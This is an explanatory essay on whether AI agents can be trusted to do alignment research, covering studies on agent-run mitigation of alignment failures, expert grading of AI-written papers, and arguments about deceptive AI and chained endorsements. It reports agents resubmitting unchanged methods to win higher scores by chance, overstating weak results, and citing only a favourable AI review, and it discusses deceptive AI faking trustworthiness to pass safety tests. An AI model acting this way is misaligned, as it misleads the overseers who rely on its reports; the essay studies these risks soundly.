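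For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on that hidden test and tried it in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. It reduced the failure in almost every comparison, and it also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are good checks of the narrow claim that the training changed behaviour beyond the tests the agents were optimising for. They don't show that the models would stay honest after months of other training or in real use.

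The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

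But the humans had one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If each score carried a random error of 3 percentage points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four about 3 points better. That is too small to explain the 65-point gap on deception, but the agents' chance to try, fail and adjust might explain much of it. *Takes on automating alignment*, a 2026 blog post, similarly suggests that people could have beaten the AI in an earlier Anthropic study if they had run as many experiments.

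Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and also did some of the checking, approving the code and confirming suspected cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 attempts, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A shortcut that Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't flag as cheating could have passed all of these reviews. The hidden tests offer some protection, because their scores don't depend on whether the reviewer understood the method.

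The paper tests for the ten failures with public benchmarks, but its results come from the team's own runs. Two related projects report similar results, but neither is a replication by an outside team. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) also reports that agents outperformed human researchers on a measurable task, and Wen and Kirchner worked on both studies. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which again came through Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes an agent that reduced several safety failures.

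Repeating the main result should be fairly cheap. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, and they estimate that running one agent costs about $4 an hour, so a full search for one failure would cost less than $1,000, excluding GPU time. An outside group would add more by writing its own tests for the same failures than by rerunning the published ones.

In an early trial closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The agent was optimising for the audit itself, so the score is less independent than in the main study. Someone who heard only that an AI had nearly matched Anthropic's own alignment training would conclude far more than the trial supports.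 The team's blog post is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the paper title's limit to well-characterised failures.

### Graders who had already answered the question

The same model did badly when there was no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when data has drifted from the expected input of a model for tabular data, which is ordinary machine learning. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for experiments.

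Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had read widely, run hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems without help. But they abandoned their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called its methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".

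Someone who has spent months on a question is unusually good at judging a new answer to it. They know which approaches look promising but fail, which datasets are too easy, and what earlier work has shown. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, saw at once that a few failed attempts to find a signal inside the model did not show that the signal was absent. A general reader might have accepted the long list of careful experiments as proof.

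Ordinary conference reviewing is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, which has the same effect as asking thirty reviewers and announcing only the nine who approved.

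The agents also had AI reviewers, and used them like a reader looking for a reassuring sign-off. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports, even though their own reviews and the other tools were far less favourable. The harsher AI reviews had found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered fatal, but they listed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

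The human graders had weaknesses too: they knew that an AI had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach, and they were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others can dispute the grades, and many of the papers' faults, such as exceeding the page limit, are easy to confirm. Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at such work.

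Judges of this kind will remain scarce, because they must have answered a question without publishing the answer and have days to spare for assessing someone else's attempt. First Proof used the same arrangement, with referees who could consult unpublished human proofs. No such judges exist for the questions that people most want AI systems to answer, such as how to tell whether a system more capable than its developers is deceiving them.

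### Trusting work that nobody can fully verify

Carlsmith suggests two ways to judge AI-produced alignment research. People can examine the work itself, perhaps with AI systems that break it into smaller questions or argue opposite sides. Or they can examine the process that produced it, as a reader who doesn't know string theory might trust a textbook because of its authors and peer review. For an AI system, this means studying how it behaves on problems that people can check and estimating how it will behave on slightly harder ones.

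He is optimistic because the checkable research can improve the methods for judging research that is harder to check. For example, AI systems could write philosophical arguments with subtle planted mistakes, and experimenters could measure which kinds of help let people find them. This is a sensible use of research that others can rerun, but experts who rely on evidence about how research was produced may all be relying on the same evidence. If ten experts approve a safety case mainly because the same tests showed that its AI author was trustworthy, those tests should count as evidence only once.

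In the discussion below his post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer (2025) describes an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher working for three months. It would create an AI that imitates six months of work, which would create one that imitates a year of work, and so on up to decades. Each step is small, so each AI would mainly have to make sure that its successor was not pretending to be trustworthy. Clymer offers this as an illustration and expects the real process to be more efficient.

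This would be a chain of endorsements in which people check only the beginning. Going from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of producing a faithful successor, and no failure was ever repaired, the whole chain would have only a 70 per cent chance of being faithful. Clymer responds to this kind of worry by arguing that errors need not build up, because a varied group of imitations could notice and correct one another's faults. That requires the imitations to have different faults, but copies of related models may share the same ones.

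Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. He asked how people could train an AI to produce good alignment arguments if they cannot tell good ones from bad ones. He imagined a funder whose judges always award the prize to the most reassuring essay. An AI trained on their verdicts would learn to be reassuring. Clymer answered that the AI should learn how careful people change their minds in response to evidence, not their current opinions. He would trust an AI that seemed competent and safe, was not faking its good behaviour, and was likely to stay that way. He agreed that preventing such faking is most of the problem, so the two disagree mainly about whether experiments can solve it.

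Jan Leike, a co-author of the earlier Anthropic study, is among the optimists. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that AI systems could make up for poor research taste by trying many things, and that people could then keep the interesting findings and have the models replicate them many times. He also thinks researchers now spend very little of their alignment time on decisions that require taste, so automating the engineering alone would help a great deal. The study by Kirgis and colleagues supports him on the engineering. Replication would remove chance findings, but a model that misunderstands what a test measures will repeat that mistake every time.

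Bowkis and colleagues make the fullest case for doubt, without assuming that any AI is trying to deceive anyone. They argue that because developers train AI systems to produce work people approve of, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a hidden test of deception so plainly that the model being tested can recognise it. They also produce so much research that reviewers will feel pressure to hurry.

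Their most relevant argument concerns ten research papers that each suggest a new AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose each experiment would expose such an AI half the time and would never accuse an innocent one. If the experiments are independent, ten clean results multiply the odds that the AI is innocent by 1,024. Now suppose all ten share an assumption about how AI systems behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong and none of the experiments would work. A deceptive AI would then pass all ten with probability

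0.9/1,024 + 0.1 = 0.101,

so the clean results multiply the odds by slightly less than 10. Another hundred papers with the same assumption could not push the figure past 10, even if every paper were competent and honestly reported.

Science normally recovers from shared mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can wait for later work, since the first clear sign of an error might be a dangerous system already in use. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay says that revenue and chip production eventually show whether AI has become more capable, but only human judgement shows whether it is aligned. Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compares the problem to aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot worked exactly as specified. It took researchers from outside the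 engineering tradition to see that meeting the specification was the wrong test.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis's paper as a reason for choosing failures with clear tests, and accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues don't deny that AI systems can do such measurable work. The practical danger is that success on the ten failures could make people readier to approve work that the study never tested. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, another blog post, contains a similar warning that early successes could make people complacent.

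### Five approvals of one safety argument

None of these studies and essays describes an endorsement cascade that has happened in alignment research. The risk is inferred from experiments, citation records and proofs in other fields, and from alignment research's dependence on expert judgement. A hypothetical case shows how few people might have checked a result that a respectable list of researchers has endorsed.

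An AI system writes a long argument that a new model is safe, and five respected researchers approve it. Anna and Ben read the whole argument. Carla and David read the same AI-written summary. Emma read neither, and approved because Anna and Ben had.

Suppose that anyone who reads the full argument judges it correctly 70 per cent of the time, and that Anna and Ben worked separately. Their two approvals multiply the odds that the argument is sound by 5.4. Emma would have approved whatever they both approved, so her approval does not change the odds.

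Carla and David depend on the summary. Suppose it leaves out the flaw in half of all flawed arguments, in which case they approve as often as they would approve a sound argument. When the summary includes the flaw, they judge as well as someone who read the full text. They would both approve a sound argument with probability 0.49, and a flawed one with probability

0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29.

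Together they multiply the odds that the argument is sound by 1.7, less than the factor of 2.3 from one person reading it. All five approvals multiply the odds by 9.2, about as much as 2.6 separate readings would. If the argument was as likely to be flawed as sound before the approvals, it still has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed after them. Someone who counted them as five independent checks would put that chance at 1.4 per cent.

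The count depends heavily on what the summary leaves out and on whether the readers miss the same flaws. The last row of the table assumes that a quarter of flawed arguments contain a flaw that none of the five readers would recognise even in the full text. The readers do better on the other flawed arguments, so each is still right 70 per cent of the time.

| Assumption | Odds that the argument is sound | Equivalent separate readings |
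| --- | --- | --- |
| All five read it separately | 69 to 1 | 5 |
| The summary never hides a flaw | 30 to 1 | 4 |
| The summary hides half of flaws | 9.2 to 1 | 2.6 |
| The summary hides every flaw | 5.4 to 1 | 2 |
| The summary hides half of flaws, and a quarter of flaws fool everyone | 3.7 to 1 | 1.5 |

If the summary hides half of the flaws and there is no shared blind spot, the best improvement is for Carla to read the argument herself. That raises the odds from 9.2:1 to about 18:1, whereas any number of extra people reading the summary would leave them below 11:1. With a shared blind spot, her reading raises them only from 3.7:1 to 3.9:1. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that AI errors will collect where reviewers don't look, the case with the blind spot is more realistic. The remedy there is a reader with a different background, or an experiment that could prove the argument wrong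 whatever the five of them think of it.
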